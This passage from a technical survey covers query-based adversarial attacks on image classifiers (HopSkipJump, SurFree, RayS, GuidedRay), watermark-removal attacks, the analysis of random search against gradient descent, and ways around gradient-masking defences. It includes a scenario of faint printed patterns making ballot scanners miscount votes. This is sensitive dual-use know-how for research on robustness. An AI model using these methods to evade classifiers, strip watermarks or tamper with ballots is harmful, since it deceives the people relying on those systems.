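| Boundary Attack | Targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump is far more efficient, but its targeted attacks remain far from the 0.96 that the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack reaches. Its $\ell_\infty$ version has the same difficulty, with a median targeted distance of 0.091 after 20,000 queries, almost twice the usual budget of 0.05. Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, met that budget with far fewer queries, though on a different network. Chen and colleagues suggest that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class can trap the search in a poor region.

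### SurFree

HopSkipJump uses some of its queries to estimate a direction, and those queries bring the picture no closer to the original. *SurFree*, by Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, skips the estimates and uses every query to try a new picture.

SurFree picks a random direction perpendicular to the line from the original to the current picture and searches in the plane containing both. If the boundary is straight within that plane, the lines from its closest point to the original and to the current picture meet at a right angle. By Thales's theorem, this point lies on the circle whose diameter runs between those two pictures, so SurFree searches only along the circle. Turning by an angle $\theta$ reduces the distance to the original from $D$ to $D\cos\theta$. SurFree tries up to three angles on each side and, if one gives an adversarial picture, uses a binary search of at most 10 queries to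 find the largest angle that still does. Each new direction is perpendicular to the previous 100, so the search does not repeat itself.

Maho and colleagues compared SurFree with HopSkipJump and two later attacks, GeoDA and QEBA, which estimate a direction using only smooth patterns. They ran untargeted attacks on a ResNet-18 with 350 ImageNet photographs, starting all the attacks from the same pictures. The table gives the share of images for which each attack came within an $\ell_2$ distance of 10, a typical pixel change of about 7 of the 255 steps between black and white.

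| Queries | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13% | 25% | 32% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 70% | 69% | 73% |

QEBA overtook SurFree at around 3,750 queries. By 10,000 queries, the average distance was 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree and 3.48 for HopSkipJump. Trying random directions therefore works better than estimating a direction in a short attack, but worse in a long one.

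SurFree's advantage over HopSkipJump comes partly from building its directions out of wave patterns in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, while HopSkipJump changes pixels independently. When SurFree also changed pixels independently, its average distance after 1,000 queries rose from 10.2 to 17.2. When it used waves across the whole picture, as GeoDA and QEBA do, it led for only about 800 queries.

On the toy classifier, SurFree would be slower than an attack that uses a good estimate. If each direction takes about 10 queries, 100 queries would bring a picture from a distance of 40 to about 34. An estimate from 100 label probes, followed by the best possible move in its plane, would bring it to about 21. The toy boundary is flat, but a real boundary curves, so an estimate made at one point may be less useful after a long step.

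### Ray search

Another number that an attacker can improve is the distance to the boundary in a fixed direction. For an original picture $x$ and a direction $v$, this is

$$g(v) = \min\{r > 0 : x + rv \text{ has the target label}\}.$$

A small change in $v$ usually changes $g$ only slightly, even though the label switches abruptly between categories. The attacker can therefore use $g$ as a score, but each measurement requires a binary search, which takes many queries to the model.

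*RayS* (Chen, 2020) uses hill climbing to reduce this distance under an $\ell_\infty$ norm. Every entry of the direction is +1 or −1, so all pixel values move up or down by the same amount. The search starts with +1 everywhere and flips the signs of one block at a time, first the whole picture, then halves, quarters and so on. It keeps each flip that shortens the distance. The attacker can reject most bad flips with one query at the current best distance, and needs a binary search only when that query returns the target label.

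On the toy classifier, a direction with 60% of its signs correct reaches the boundary when each pixel has changed by 0.1. Flipping a block of 100 wrong signs reduces this distance to 0.091, and it falls to the budget of 0.03 once five sixths of the signs are correct. The search is similar to Square Attack's but uses distance instead of the margin. Chen found defended models whose robust accuracy was up to 28% lower under RayS than under PGD.

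### The same steps against watermark detectors

Researchers had attacked yes-or-no systems in this way long before they attacked image classifiers. A digital watermark is a hidden pattern in an image, often used to protect copyright, and a detector reports whether the pattern is present. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) shows that removing a watermark and evading a classifier are the same optimisation problem, since both require the smallest change that crosses a boundary. According to Maho and colleagues, the binary search, the gradient estimate at the boundary and the restriction to fewer dimensions all go back to watermarking research that began in 1997.

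HopSkipJump has been called very similar to the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, which Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González designed for an attacker who sees only the detector's yes or no (*The blind Newton sensitivity attack*, 2006). That attack scales a random change until the image reaches the boundary, alters one pixel of the change slightly, and measures the new distance to the boundary. Repeating this for every pixel gives the gradient of the distance, and the attacker then takes a step that reduces the distance. This way of estimating the gradient is closer to ray search, because each slope requires a new binary search, while HopSkipJump uses one query per random direction.

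Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007), in *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, used boundary searches to estimate the gradient on three contest images of 512 by 512 pixels. A full gradient takes 262,144 searches, one for each pixel, which is far more than the contest's detector allowed. They first found the system's secret key by trying possible keys for nine days, and then ran the detector on their own computers. One round of the attack removed each watermark with a typical change of about 0.0014 per pixel. When they estimated only 4,096 of the gradient's 262,144 components, the change was still below 0.01. John Earl, who took part in the contest, needed just over 1,500 detector calls for changes of about 0.013 to 0.018. According to Maho and colleagues, who modeled SurFree on Earl's work, his attack used random directions and did not estimate a gradient.

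A second group, in Siena, re-implemented the Blind Newton attack from a step-by-step description. In *Putting Reproducible Signal Processing into Practice*, Barni, Pérez-González and colleagues report final results virtually identical to the original version's on three of four watermarking methods. They attribute the difference on the fourth to the original version's use of second derivatives.

### Targeted attacks in 2026

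Ray search is hard to start in a targeted attack because many directions never reach the target category at any distance. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested directions made from the signs of the difference between the original image and a second image. When the second image came from the target category, the direction reached the target category for 39% of images on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. When it came from another category, the figures were 21% and 0.5%. Even a real example of the target often gives a direction that fails, since the signs don't record how much each pixel should change.

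GuidedRay makes many versions of the target picture by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours. Each version gives a direction, which GuidedRay tests with one query. It starts ray search from the first direction that reaches the target category. Yuan and colleagues compared it with HopSkipJump, RayS and Bounce, another label-only attack. The table gives targeted success rates within 5,000 queries, using random target categories and one example picture of the target category.

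| Model and images | $\ell_\infty$ budget | RayS | HopSkipJump | Bounce | GuidedRay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 38.9% | 51.8% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 3.0% | 16.6% | 26.1% | 30.4% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.2 | 0% | 35.5% | 29.0% | 40.2% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | not tested | 1.2% | 1.3% | 5.7% |

The first three rows each use 1,000 images. GuidedRay's success rate on CIFAR-100 is less than half its rate on CIFAR-10, which has images of the same size but a tenth as many categories. The ImageNet budget is four times the usual 0.05, enough for plainly visible changes, yet the best attack still failed on most images. With 30 examples of the target instead of one, GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose to 77.4%.

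In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) reduce the search space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They estimate the direction of the boundary in the compressed representation and add the resulting change to the original picture. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet vision transformer, the average $\ell_2$ distance after 10,000 queries was 6.3, compared with 10.7 for HopSkipJump. On an adversarially trained transformer, the distances were 17.1 and 44.7. The attacker needs a pretrained autoencoder. The comparison also may not be strictly label-only. If the compressed starting picture loses the target label, the method adjusts it by minimising cross-entropy, which an attacker cannot calculate from the target model's labels alone.

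## Whether random search is equivalent to following the gradient

With small steps on a smooth objective, hill climbing moves in the gradient's direction on average, so in that sense it is a slow way of following the gradient. But the two methods can still finish at different images or need very different numbers of queries.

### The average step

In the simplest version of random search, the attacker adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, queries the model and keeps the new image if the margin has risen. Each change has a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. If $\sigma$ is small enough for the gradient to stay constant within a step, the perpendicular part doesn't affect the margin, so only the part along the gradient determines whether the attacker keeps the change.

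That part is a single Gaussian number $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the picture has. If $z$ is negative, the attacker returns to the old picture and has not moved. The average movement along the gradient per query is therefore

$$\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma.$$

The parts of the random changes that are perpendicular to the gradient average to zero, because each is as likely as its opposite and the attacker is equally likely to keep either.

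Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, derived this result for the weights of a neural network by adapting a proof from the 1990s about simulated particles. Written for the margin, their equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla m}{\|\nabla m\|} + \eta(t),$$

where $t$ counts queries and $\eta$ is random noise with a variance of $\sigma^2/2$ per pixel per query. Physicists call this a Langevin equation and use it for a particle that drifts in one direction while random collisions push it around. The variance is half of $\sigma^2$ because the attacker keeps only half of the changes.

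The equation divides the gradient by its length, so the average step is as long on a gentle slope as on a steep one. Whitelam and colleagues also analysed a search that sometimes accepts a worse result. Its average step is proportional to the gradient, as in ordinary gradient descent, but its noise has twice the variance of the noise in the first search.

The result was tested by training small networks to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 separate hill-climbing runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced, with the individual runs scattered around it. With larger random changes, the search no longer matched gradient descent but could still learn, and with very large changes it stopped learning.

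The derivation assumes only a smooth function of many variables, so it holds for the margin as a function of the pixels as well as for functions of weights. It does not hold when a picture is at the edge of its perturbation budget or has pixels close to 0 or 1, because clipping then changes the average step.

Gaussian changes have no preferred direction, so when the steps are small, only the gradient can give the average step a direction. If the random changes have preferred directions, the average step changes too. Whitelam and colleagues show that when each variable has its own standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the search multiplies each slope by $\sigma_i^2$. SimBA, which changes one pixel at a time by a fixed amount, moves every pixel equally far on average whatever its slope, so its average step follows the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does.

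Similar results exist for other kinds of evolutionary search. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes a 2023 proof by Kucharavy and colleagues that a class of algorithms from population genetics becomes equivalent, in a limit, to stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training networks. The randomness that makes this method "stochastic" comes from using a random sample of the data at each step, whereas in hill climbing it comes from the random changes to the picture. A gradient attack on a single picture normally has neither kind of randomness.

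### How small the steps must be

The slopes must stay nearly constant within a step, and how fast they change depends on curvature. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ are the curvatures along a set of directions at right angles to each other, and its trace, $\text{tr}\,H$, is their sum. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, gives the condition

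$$\|\nabla U\| \gg \sigma\lambda_{\max},$$

where $U$ is the loss that the search tries to lower and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. The condition always fails close to a peak or a valley floor, where the slope approaches zero. In a test on a network with 241 parameters, the average of 480 runs stopped matching gradient descent once the slope had shrunk to about $\sigma\lambda_{\max}$.

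With many pixels, this condition can be too weak. A Gaussian change moves the picture in every direction at once, so the effects of curvature add up to $\frac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\text{tr}\,H$ on average, while the slope contributes a change of typical size $\sigma\|\nabla U\|$. Suppose the slope has length 1 and the curvature is 1 in each of 10,000 directions. Judged by the largest curvature alone, $\sigma = 0.01$ would be small enough. But curvature would then raise the loss by 0.5 on average, and the slope would typically change it by only 0.01, so the attacker would reject practically every change. The slope determines which changes are kept only if $\sigma$ is well below 0.0002.

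Gaussian gradient estimates have a similar limit. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) shows that on cubic functions their error grows as $\sigma^2 d$, where $d$ is the number of variables. So $\sigma$ must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$ for the estimate to approach the true gradient as $d$ grows. For an Inception v3 input image, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 0.002, or half the step between adjacent pixel levels.

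Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels before and after fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples. Fine-tuning sharply reduced the curvature, and single-step attacks became almost as effective as long ones. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM, a single-step attack, and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After fine-tuning, the accuracies were 61.0% and 56.9%, respectively.

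This seems to conflict with Durgule's finding that the gradient turned sharply after one step on a strongly trained model. The two may be compatible, because how much the gradient turns depends on the curvature relative to the slope. If adversarial training also makes the slopes much smaller, even mild curvature can turn the gradient.

### The noise on the toy classifier

The toy classifier has no curvature, so the average step follows the gradient exactly for any $\sigma$. The attack must move the image a distance of 2 in that direction, or 0.02 per pixel, to succeed.

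With $\sigma = 0.001$, each query moves the margin by 0.0004 on average, so the attack takes about 5,000 queries, half as many as SimBA. However, the attacker also keeps about 2,500 random sideways changes, which leave noise with a standard deviation of $0.001 \times \sqrt{2{,}500} = 0.05$ in every pixel. The useful change to each pixel is only 0.02, and the budget is 0.03. Limiting each pixel's total change to the budget would reduce the gain in the margin from 2 to about 0.9, and the attack would fail.

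Smaller steps reduce the noise, but slowly.

| $\sigma$ | Queries | Useful change per pixel | Noise per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 0.00004 | 125,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

These figures do not account for clipping during the search. With noise of 0.01, about one pixel in six still exceeds the budget. Clipping those pixels at the end leaves a gain of 1.9, so a slightly longer search would succeed.

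If $s$ is the useful change per pixel and $\nu$ is the noise, the number of queries works out as

$$T = \pi d\left(\frac{s}{\nu}\right)^2.$$

The number of queries needed is proportional to the number of pixels. If the margin were linear, an Inception v3 image would need about 3.4 million queries to reduce the noise to half the size of the useful change.

Averaging several runs does not save queries. An attacker who ran the search 25 times with $\sigma = 0.001$ and averaged the final pictures would also reduce the noise from 0.05 to 0.01, but would use the same 125,000 queries. Describing the search as a gradient step "on average" therefore leaves out most of the queries, because the noise averages out only over many runs and the attacker has to make the queries for each one.

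Hill climbing also estimates the gradient, but inefficiently. After $T$ queries on a linear function of $d$ variables, the squared cosine between its total movement and the gradient is about $T/(T+\pi d)$. For HopSkipJump's estimate from labels, it is about $T/(T+\frac{\pi}{2}d)$, so HopSkipJump reaches the same accuracy with half the queries. It needs fewer because it subtracts the perturbations that fail, while hill climbing discards them.

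### Choosing the best of several changes

In each round, the attacker can test $M$ changes to the same picture instead of one and keep the best, or keep the old picture if none helps. Whitelam shows that this also follows the gradient on average. For large $M$, the average step per round approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$, because the largest of $M$ Gaussian numbers grows very slowly with $M$.

With $M = 100$, the average step is about 6.3 times as long as in plain hill climbing but takes 100 times as many queries. The longer steps partly make up for this by letting the attacker choose a smaller $\sigma$, which reduces the noise. On the toy classifier, reducing the noise to 0.01 takes about 6,400 rounds instead of 125,000, but those rounds use 640,000 queries. Testing many changes at once therefore makes sense for an attacker who can run queries in parallel and is short of time, but an attacker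 who pays per query should test them one at a time.

This result covers random changes followed by selection. GenAttack also combines pairs of pictures, and Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated evolutionary schemes do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

### When the cost depends on the number of variables

Without a budget, sideways noise matters only if the loss curves in those directions. Whitelam uses this to explain how evolutionary methods can train networks with millions or even billions of weights. In plain hill climbing, the expected change in the loss per query is

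$$-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\|\nabla U\| + \frac{\sigma^2}{4}\,\text{tr}\,H.$$

The first term is the progress along the gradient, and the second is the loss that curvature adds. The second term is half of $\frac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\text{tr}\,H$ because the search keeps half of the changes. A larger $\sigma$ increases both terms, and the best $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\|\nabla U\|^2/(2\pi\,\text{tr}\,H)$ per query.

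Gradient descent has a different limit. Its steps must be short enough not to overshoot in the most strongly curved direction, which allows it to lower the loss by about $\|\nabla U\|^2/\lambda_{\max}$ per step. Dividing one rate by the other gives the slowdown:

$$S = 2\pi\,\frac{\text{tr}\,H}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

The fraction $\text{tr}\,H/\lambda_{\max}$ is the effective rank, which is roughly the number of strongly curved directions. If every direction is equally curved, it equals the number of variables. If a few directions account for most of the curvature, it can be tiny. Whitelam describes the curvatures with a power law, in which the $k$th largest is proportional to $k^{-a}$. For as many variables as an Inception v3 picture has, this gives:

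| Exponent $a$ | Effective rank | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all directions equally curved) | 268,203 | 1.7 million |
| 0.8 | 56 | 355 |
| 1 | 13 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 3.9 | 24 |

Studies of trained networks have found exponents between about 0.8 and 1.3 for the weights. *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) cites low effective rank as a reason gradient-free fine-tuning works on large language models.

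Whitelam presents the slowdown estimate as a scaling argument because it assumes a fixed Hessian with only positive eigenvalues. In simulations that met this assumption, the estimate scaled correctly with the number of variables over five orders of magnitude. When all curvatures are equal, the exact slowdown is known to be 4.9 times the number of variables, so the estimate's factor of $2\pi$ is about 27% too high.

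### Curvature in the pixels

The exponents for weights may not apply to pixels. A large network's loss has many flat directions because many combinations of its weights can change while barely affecting its output on the training data. An image has no such surplus of trained parameters, so the curvature of the loss with respect to its pixels has to be measured separately.

Existing measurements show that curvature is concentrated in a few directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated all 3,072 eigenvalues for small colour pictures, averaged them over 100 test images, and found that only a few were large. The most strongly curved direction was also fairly close to the gradient. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between them was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions, and it rose to 0.90 after the extra adversarial training.

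Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, give a reason for this in ReLU networks, which consist of linear pieces. Within one piece, the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is

$$H = W\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top,$$

where $p$ lists the category probabilities and each column of $W$ is the gradient of one logit. Its rank is at most the number of categories, however many pixels the picture has. Singla and colleagues also prove that with many categories and a very confident prediction, the Hessian has a rank of nearly one, and its main direction is nearly parallel to the gradient. Under those conditions, the slowdown formula gives a factor of only about six.

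The effect of curvature also depends on the attack's objective. The slowdown formula applies to a targeted attack that lowers the target's cross-entropy, because this Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. An untargeted attack instead raises the true category's cross-entropy, so the same curvature helps the attacker and the formula no longer applies. For a margin computed from logits, the Hessian is zero within each linear piece. Curvature appears only when a step crosses from one piece to another, which is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared gradients a small but finite distance apart.

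### Why the budget brings the number of pixels back

The effective-rank argument does not carry over unchanged to attacks on the toy classifier. If the classifier has two categories and the attacker lowers the target's cross-entropy, the loss curves only along the gradient. The effective rank is then 1, so hill climbing should be only about six times slower than gradient descent, but the direct calculation gave 125,000 queries.

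The difference comes from the size of the steps. The formula's best $\sigma$ is

$$\sigma^* = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\|\nabla U\|}{\text{tr}\,H},$$

which is about 6.7 per pixel at the start of this attack, although the whole range from black to white is only 1. When training a network, large sideways movements are harmless if the loss is flat in those directions. In an adversarial attack they use up the budget even when they have no effect on the margin.

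An $\ell_2$ penalty on the change, such as the one in the Carlini-Wagner attack, adds the term $\|\delta\|_2^2$, which has a curvature of 2 along every pixel. On the toy classifier, where the margin has no curvature, this term raises the effective rank to 10,000 and the slowdown to about 63,000. The number of pixels therefore matters again when the attacker has to keep the total change small, so the concentrated curvature of real networks is not enough on its own to make Gaussian hill climbing efficient.

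Practical attacks avoid much of this inefficiency by choosing better random changes. Square Attack, for example, keeps each pixel's perturbation at the $\ell_\infty$ limit, so sideways changes cannot build up.

### Where the search ends

Random search and gradient ascent can end at different points even if their steps have the same average direction. For example, suppose a single pixel's change can lie between −1 and 1, and the margin has a peak of −0.1 at 0.3 and a higher peak of 0.4 at −0.5, with a valley between them. The margin rises to the right at zero, so a gradient attack that starts at zero and takes small steps climbs to 0.3 and fails. Hill climbing with $\sigma = 0.01$ also fails, but with $\sigma = 0.5$ it may jump across the valley and succeed. If some runs finish at each peak, the average of their endpoints lies between the peaks, where the attack may fail.

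Whitelam and colleagues point out that a search that never accepts a worse result has no guarantee of finding the best point. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) makes a similar point about evolving populations, where a narrow spread of candidates commits the population to the nearest peak and too wide a spread makes it lose fitness near the top. Hill climbing avoids that loss because it keeps the old picture when a change makes it worse, but it rejects almost all very large changes.

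Variation between runs can also help an attacker, who needs only one run to succeed. If the average loss over many runs equals the loss from gradient descent, some runs must do at least as well as gradient descent, and usually some do better.

### What Square Attack's convergence proof covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a version of random search reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. Let $g$ be the objective the attacker wants to lower. The proof requires that $g$ is smooth, with a constant $L$ limiting how quickly its gradient can change. The random changes $\delta$ must average to zero and satisfy two conditions for every direction $v$:

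$$\mathbb{E}\|\delta\|_2^2 \leq \gamma_t^2 C, \qquad \mathbb{E}|\langle\delta,v\rangle| \geq \tilde C\gamma_t\|v\|_2.$$

The first keeps the steps short, with $\gamma_t$ as the step size. The second requires a typical change to have some component along every direction, so that no possible gradient is invisible to the search. Suppose the step size is $\gamma/\sqrt{T}$ for a search of $T$ rounds. Let $G$ be the smallest expected length of the gradient in any round, and let $D$ be the furthest that $g$ could fall from its starting value. Then

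$$G \leq \frac{1}{\sqrt T}\left(\frac{2D}{\gamma\tilde C}+\frac{\gamma CL}{\tilde C}\right).$$

Running the search four times as long halves this bound. The search may end at a peak, a saddle or a flat region, and the classifier may still give the picture there its original label.

The attack in its usual form does not meet the second condition. Imagine a gradient shaped like a checkerboard, with slopes of +1 and −1 on alternate pixels. A square with an even number of pixels on each side covers equally many of each. If all its pixels move by the same amount, the effects cancel and the margin does not change, so the search learns nothing from a large gradient. (The paper's formula for this pattern uses the exponent $kl$, for which a 2-by-2 square does not cancel. It presumably should be $k+l$.)

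The guarantee's condition does hold for a variant that draws a separate random sign for every pixel in the square. This variant needed about twice as many queries on ResNet-50 as the usual attack, because real gradients tend to have similar values at neighboring pixels.

Even this variant met only some of the proof's requirements in the experiments. The proof has no perturbation budget and lets the steps shrink toward zero, while the attack projects every image back into its budget and changes each pixel by a fixed amount. The proof also requires smooth activation functions, but ResNet-50 uses ReLU. The proof therefore makes it plausible that random search ends at the kind of point where a gradient attack would stop, but does not establish this for the attacks used in practice.

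El Bakkali El Kadi and Saadi (2025), in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of the Stochastic Three Points Algorithm*, give stronger results for a method close to SimBA. At each step, the method tries a random step in both directions and keeps the best of the two new points and the current one. On smooth functions, the gradient converges to zero with probability 1. On smooth convex functions, the expected gap from the lowest possible value shrinks in proportion to $d/T$, where $d$ is the number of variables and $T$ is the number of steps, so the number of steps needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows with the number of variables.

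The guarantee for random search has the same dependence on $d$ when the changes are Gaussian, because $C/\tilde C^2$ is then proportional to $d$. This is consistent with the effective-rank argument, because $L$ bounds the curvature in every direction, so the guarantee covers the case where all directions are as strongly curved as the worst one. If only a few are, the search can be much faster than the guarantee.

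### Two modules that have to agree

One thought experiment seems to show that random search and gradient descent behave completely differently. A network contains two identical modules and passes on their output if they match, but produces nonsense if they differ. A random change to the weights almost never alters both modules in the same way, so selection rejects it and the modules never change. Gradient descent can alter both at once, because the steepest direction is the one in which they change together.

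The same thing can happen with pixels. Suppose the margin is

$$m = -1 + a + b - 1000(a-b)^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the changes to two pixels. At $a = b = 0$ both slopes are 1, so the gradient raises the pixels together and the last term stays at zero. Hill climbing with $\sigma = 0.1$ usually makes them differ, and the attacker keeps only about 3% of the changes. With 100 such pairs added together, the attacker would keep practically none.

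With $\sigma = 0.00001$, however, the attacker keeps about 49% of the changes for one pair and 44% for 100 pairs. The penalty shrinks with the square of the step size, while the gain shrinks only in proportion to it, so below a certain step size the slope again determines which changes the attacker keeps. The counterexample therefore no longer holds in the small-step limit, as long as the function is smooth.

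If a smooth check blocked the gradient whenever the two modules agreed, the modules would be useless. Let $C(f_1,f_2)$ be their combined output. Blocking the gradient would require both partial derivatives of $C$ to be zero wherever $f_1 = f_2$. The derivative of $C(x,x)$ is the sum of these partial derivatives, so it would also be zero everywhere. The network would then produce the same output for every value on which the modules agreed. If the modules do affect the output, the gradient is nonzero somewhere, and small random steps from there will follow it on average.

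If the check is perfectly sharp, so that the slightest disagreement makes the output jump, Gaussian changes of any size break the match and hill climbing never moves. But the function then has no gradient either. Software that computes derivatives may still produce a number by ignoring the comparison, and whether that number helps depends on the check's implementation. If the check returns the first module's output, for example, the software computes a derivative for that module alone, and following it breaks the match.

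Gradient descent also has trouble with steep smooth checks. In the two-pixel example, it can take long steps because the line $a = b$ is straight and the attack starts exactly on it. If the line curved, or rounding errors pushed the pixels slightly apart, steps longer than a few ten-thousandths would jump back and forth across it. Random search is slower than gradient descent because of the number of pairs. With 100 pairs, there are 100 equally sharp directions and the effective rank is 100, which gives a slowdown of about 630.

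An attacker who knows about the check can avoid that extra work by changing the two pixels in each pair by the same amount. For example, if a classifier rejected scanned forms on which two copies of a number differed, the attacker could search over changes that affect both copies identically.

Large steps can also help random search find improvements that the slope does not show. If the margin is $m = -0.01 + ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the changes to two pixels and both start at zero, changing either pixel alone has no effect. Both slopes are therefore zero, and a gradient attack does not move. But half of all random changes to both pixels give $a$ and $b$ the same sign, and all of these raise the margin.

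## Where the gradient misleads and search succeeds

The margin $-0.01 + ab$ is a small example of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist within the budget but the gradient doesn't lead to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on masking. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" when masking follows from a defence's design. Masking can also arise unintentionally in ordinary training.

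Search can succeed where the gradient is useless, but only if its perturbations are large enough to affect the score. A white-box attacker can often repair the gradient instead, and the best repair depends on why it failed.

### Outputs that round to zero

In an untargeted attack, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is that category's probability, minus 1 for the true category. If the network is so confident that the true category's probability rounds to 1 and the others round to 0, all these derivatives are zero, so backpropagation gives a gradient of zero for every pixel.

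Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found this problem in networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They studied the risk that a compromised printing company could add a faint pattern to empty bubbles so that a scanner counts them as votes. For one marked bubble, a network gave logits of 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability of "blank" should have been about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, but that is below the normal range of 32-bit numbers, and the computer returned zero. A similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 had a probability of about $10^{-16}$ for "blank", and its gradient was not zero. FGSM or PGD with sign steps can still use a gradient that small, because they ignore its size.

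These networks had no added defence. For a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly marked or blank bubbles, the gradient at the first PGD step was zero for all 1,000 bubbles tested. APGD with cross-entropy left its accuracy at 100% even when the attack could change any pixel from black to white. When Mahmood and colleagues used the difference between the two logits instead of cross-entropy, accuracy fell to 50% at a budget of 64/255 and to 0% with no effective limit. For a second ResNet-20, trained on ambiguous marks as well, using the logit difference reduced accuracy from 16.8% to 0% at a budget of 4/255.

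The attack therefore needed a better objective rather than search. Even cross-entropy might have worked in a targeted form, because the same formula gives the loss for the opposite label derivatives of 1 and −1 when the network is completely confident in the true label.

A search that sees only probabilities would have the same difficulty as the original attack. If the model returns exactly 1 and 0 both before and after a change, hill climbing cannot tell whether the change helped. A service that reports six decimal places returns these same values whenever the two logits differ by more than about 14.5, so a black-box attacker may need larger changes or access to the logits.

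### Preprocessing without a slope

Some defences apply an operation with no useful derivative to the picture before the model classifies it. JPEG compression, for example, includes rounding, whose graph is a staircase with a slope of zero on every step and no defined slope at the jumps.

Suppose the toy classifier first rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels. Its gradient is now zero almost everywhere, although rounding barely changes the picture. An attacker can ignore the rounding when calculating the gradient and recover the weights $w$. The budget of 0.03 is 7.65 levels, so a pixel that starts exactly on a level moves 8 levels after rounding. If every pixel moves this far, the margin rises by about 3.1 and the attack succeeds.

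Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. If $g$ is the preprocessing and $f$ is the classifier, the attacker runs the real $f(g(x))$ forward but replaces $g$ with a differentiable stand-in during backpropagation. The simplest stand-in leaves the picture unchanged, which gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The real $g$ has to stay in the forward pass so that the attacker computes the gradient at the picture the classifier actually receives. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reports that using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes was much less effective or didn't work at all. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary gradient attack because the stand-in makes each step slightly wrong.

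One of the defences they broke, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defence's developers had designed an attack for this encoding, and it left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with ramps in the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 0%. (Their formula recovers the encoding by rounding the ramps down, which would make every entry zero. It presumably should round up.)

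Adding adversarial training raised the encoding's accuracy to 80% against the developers' attack, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding did better, at about 50%. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network with the encoding had been trained against a weak attack and had not adapted to a stronger one.

### Models that change at random

Other defences add randomness every time the model runs, so a gradient from one run may not help on the next. One ImageNet defence resized each picture by a random amount and then added a border of random width on each side. Its developers attacked a fixed set of these variations, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and considered an attack on the full range computationally impossible.

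Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over new random variations at each step. If $t$ is a random transformation of the picture, this works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))].$$

The attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the randomly chosen target label for every image, even when it had to work in all ten runs to count as a success. Against a defence that randomly switches off neurons, sampling ten gradients per step was enough to reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

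Randomness also makes search harder. One SimBA step on the toy classifier changes the margin by 0.0003. If the model added random noise of 0.01 to the margin in every run, the attacker could correctly tell whether a step helped only about 51% of the time. The attacker would have to average about 2,200 runs of each picture to reduce the noise to the size of the step. Noise that does not depend on the pixels would not change the true gradient.

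### Gradients that vanish in long computations

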